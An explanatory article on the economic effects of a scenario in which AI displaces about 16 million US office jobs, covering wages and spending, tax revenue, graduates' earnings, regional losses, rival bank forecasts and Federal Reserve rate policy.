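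The shift from wages to profits would reduce spending, because company owners are mostly well off and spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. For example, if workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40 cents, moving $272 billion from workers to owners would reduce spending by $136 billion, or about 0.4% of the economy. That would slow growth noticeably, but it would not cause a recession on its own.

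All of this could happen without high unemployment. If Anna's post stays empty and Ben becomes a waiter, everyone is working and no current employee has had a pay cut, but a smaller share of the insurer's income goes to its staff.

### Taxes

The federal government gets much more of its revenue from taxing wages than from taxing profits. About half comes from individual income tax and about a third from payroll taxes, while corporate income tax brings in roughly a tenth.

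A single person earning $85,000 pays about $10,000 in federal income tax. The worker and employer together pay another $13,000 for Social Security and Medicare. If the $85,000 went to companies instead, and half of it was profit taxed at the corporate rate of 21%, the government would collect about $9,000 instead of $23,000. That is a loss of $14,000 per job, or $45 billion for the first 3.2 million jobs and about $225 billion a year (around 4% of federal revenue) for all 16 million.

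This is an upper estimate of the lost tax revenue, because some people would find other work, some of what AI companies spend becomes taxable pay for electricians and chip designers, and shareholders pay tax on dividends. But it is fairly clear that revenue would fall, at a time when more people needed help.

States would be affected sooner, since nearly all of them have to balance their budgets. Their income and sales tax revenue began to fall after September 2008, and they cut jobs. The federal government gave them nearly $60 billion in relief in 2009. Congress acted quickly because the crisis was obvious. A state that collected slightly less income tax each year because its insurers had stopped hiring would find it harder to argue for relief.

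### Young people who miss a first job

People who start their careers when unemployment is high earn less for years. Lisa Kahn (2010), in *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy*, followed white American men who graduated from college between 1979 and 1989. For each percentage point increase in the unemployment rate at graduation, they earned 6% to 7% less at first and about 2.5% less 15 years later.

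Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found smaller losses among Canadian men in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*. A 5-point rise in unemployment reduced their initial earnings by about 9%. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten. Graduates had started at worse employers and gradually moved to better ones.

If AI displacement raised unemployment by 1.8 points, the Canadian results would imply an initial loss of about 3% for new graduates, and Kahn's would imply 11% to 13%. Neither study fits the scenario well. Recessions make it hard for everyone to find work, but unfilled roles hit beginners hardest, so the national unemployment rate would understate how hard it was for them to find work. The Canadian graduates also recovered by changing employers. If insurers and banks left roles unfilled for five years, Ben would have fewer employers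 to move to, and a new class of graduates would start competing with him every summer.

A loss of 9% that fades to nothing over ten years adds up to less than half a year's pay. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that men who lost a steady job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the rest of their careers when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' when it was above 8%.

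On these numbers, an unfilled role does less financial harm than a layoff, which is an argument for shrinking by attrition. But the harm from unfilled roles is harder to notice. A laid-off claims handler can point to the job she lost, and the closure of a large office will draw the local congressman's attention. Graduates who earn 5% less than they might have earned can't point to a similar event, and many will assume they chose the wrong degree.

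### Losses in the same places

The bank's main worry was that displacement could be concentrated in particular occupations or regions, which it thought could create greater economic and political pressure, according to webindia123.

The best-known evidence on regions comes from a study of Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labor markets and compared them by how heavily their factories competed with Chinese goods. To rule out other causes of factory decline, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to predict which American industries would face more competition.

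Between 1990 and 2007, the areas that faced more import competition had higher unemployment, fewer people in the labor force and lower wages. The damage spread beyond factories, because laid-off workers looked for jobs in local shops and services while their neighbors had less money to spend there. Government payments for disability, retirement and medical care also rose. Import competition explained about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment over the period. The three economists later found that many of the affected areas had not recovered more than a decade after the shock.

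Contrary to expectations, relatively few people moved away from places without work. PIMCO also cites Autor's finding that some groups, particularly men of prime working age, left the labor force.

Office work is in different places from factory work. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, found in 2025 that exposure to generative AI was highest in large, high-wage metropolitan areas such as San Jose, San Francisco and Washington, and lower in many of the factory and farming areas that earlier automation had hurt. The large cities should cope better than a town that depended on one furniture plant, because they have many kinds of employer and a lot of college graduates, who move more readily than factory workers did.

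Some smaller cities, such as Bloomington in Illinois, Des Moines and Hartford, resemble that town because they depend heavily on insurance. If knowledge jobs made up 60% of a city's employment, were mostly of a kind that AI can do, and shrank by 9% a year, the city would lose 5.4% of its jobs in a year. That is much faster than the country lost jobs in the Great Recession. Another city with few offices might lose 0.3%. Averaged together, such losses could look unremarkable in the national figures.

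Unfilled roles would slow the damage in such a city, because existing employees would keep paying their mortgages and eating out. But young people would leave or not come, and the city's population would gradually age. Moving would help them only if the losses were regional. If every insurer in the country had stopped hiring claims handlers, moving from Des Moines to Chicago wouldn't help Ben, and he would have to change occupation.

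### What could offset the losses

If employers produced the same output with 16 million fewer people, output per worker would be about 11% higher after five years, adding roughly 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. PIMCO notes that US labor productivity has risen nearly fourfold since 1960, which is also about 2% a year, so the scenario would double the long-run pace. The country as a whole would be richer and could in principle compensate the people who lost out.

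History gives some reason to expect new work as well. As productivity rose fourfold, the total hours Americans worked more than doubled, roughly in line with the supply of workers. PIMCO concludes that new technology has not caused lasting mass unemployment. But it adds that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, so jobs could disappear before new ones with similar pay exist.

If competition forced the insurer to pass its savings on through lower prices, its customers would have more money to spend elsewhere, and the businesses they spent it at would need more staff. This would do more for total employment than for fairness, because each customer's gain would be small compared with Ben's loss.

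The investment boom also creates jobs, but few compared with the losses in the scenario. In November 2026, manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, with help from AI investment, and construction firms added 8,000, according to Rainey. Health care, which has been growing for other reasons, added 17,000. These 38,000 jobs equal about a seventh of the 267,000 a month that AI would displace if two-thirds of the losses were American, and about half of the 77,000 a month it would displace if the US share were 19%.

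Building data centers also takes far more people than running them. If construction slowed before AI had created other kinds of work, AI would keep displacing workers without the construction jobs that had been an important offset.

### How other forecasts compare

The scenario is hard to reconcile with J.P. Morgan Private Bank's own forecast of 1.5% to 2% growth in 2027. If payrolls fell by 2%, output per worker would have to rise by about 4% that year for the economy to grow that much. The bank expects AI's productivity gains to come gradually and peak towards the end of the decade.

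Goldman Sachs has a more detailed forecast. In October, its economist Joseph Briggs expected AI to displace up to 9% of US workers and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In June, Briggs had estimated the 9% at about 15 million people over a decade. That total is close to J.P. Morgan's 16 million but is spread over twice as long, so the yearly pace is about half.

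The two banks differ more on how the losses would happen. In Goldman's forecast, slower hiring accounts for only a quarter of the total, whereas J.P. Morgan thought "much" of the adjustment could come from unfilled roles. The evidence since 2022 favors J.P. Morgan's view because the weakness has been in hiring, as Irwin and Brown also reported in November. But there has been no recession in that time, and Briggs expects employers to put off most of their automation until one comes.

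He looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years. He also found that when unemployment was already rising, a productivity gain from technology raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 points more than at other times. Job losses could therefore lead to more job losses. If displacement raised unemployment by 1.8 points, the historical pattern would imply a further fall of about 7% in employment in the most disrupted occupations. The pattern might not hold for AI, but it is a good reason not to assume losses would be spread evenly over five years.

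Goldman's estimate has also risen by more than a third in about a year. The earlier estimate, from August 2025, was 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14%. The main assumption, that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15%, has not changed, so a rise this large means the estimate is not very firmly grounded.

PIMCO estimates that 4% to 7% of the US labor market, or about 6 million to 11 million jobs, has a high likelihood of displacement. The 16 million is well above that range, and the 8 million implied by a one-third US share is inside it. PIMCO's estimate counts vulnerable jobs without giving a time frame, so AI could take much longer than five years to displace them. PIMCO also calculated that displacing 2% of workers outside the most exposed sectors would eliminate nearly a million jobs and raise unemployment by half a percentage point.

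### What interest rates can do

The Federal Reserve normally fights unemployment by cutting interest rates. Borrowing becomes cheaper, people and businesses spend more, and employers need more staff. Rate cuts work well when weak spending causes the unemployment, so they would help with the part of the scenario in which lower pay leads to lower spending. JP Morgan thought the first effect of mass displacement would be falling prices, which would leave the Federal Reserve free to cut rates.

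Cutting interest rates works less well if the insurer doesn't need another claims handler however much business it does. Lower rates could still create jobs elsewhere, but if Ben isn't qualified for them, employers will compete for the people who are, pushing up pay and prices. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in February 2026 that rate cuts might not relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation.

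The chairman, Kevin Warsh, has been more optimistic. He had argued that AI would make the economy more efficient, allowing it to grow without inflation and potentially allowing the Federal Reserve to lower rates. But he spent more time on the risks in a speech on 16 November, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). He warned of widespread job losses, and said unemployment could also rise if AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. Federal Reserve staff have begun to work through both kinds of scenario.

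A fall in share prices could lead to job losses even at companies that don't use AI. PIMCO cites research suggesting that firms cut employment by about 1% for every 10% fall in their share price. PIMCO applied this ratio to 37 companies highly exposed to AI whose shares had dropped, and estimated a loss of nearly 90,000 jobs. Interest rate cuts would be a suitable response to that kind of slump.

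For now, though, the Federal Reserve is moving toward higher interest rates. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data center construction for part of the rise in inflation, and after October's price figures they signaled support for further rate increases, possibly starting in December. AI may therefore be raising interest rates before it has displaced many workers. Higher rates might slow data center construction, but they would also discourage hiring in general, making it harder for new graduates to find work.

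Economists disagree about where interest rates will settle in the long run. Heavy investment in AI tends to push up the *neutral rate*, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. But people who worry about their jobs save more, which pushes it down. PIMCO cites New York Fed president John Williams, who has noted that the forces that reduced labor's share of income in the past coincided with a lower neutral rate.

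The Federal Reserve sets one policy rate for the whole country, so it can't cut rates just for claims handlers in Des Moines while hospitals elsewhere are short of nurses. Congress and the states decide on retraining, longer unemployment benefits and help for particular cities.
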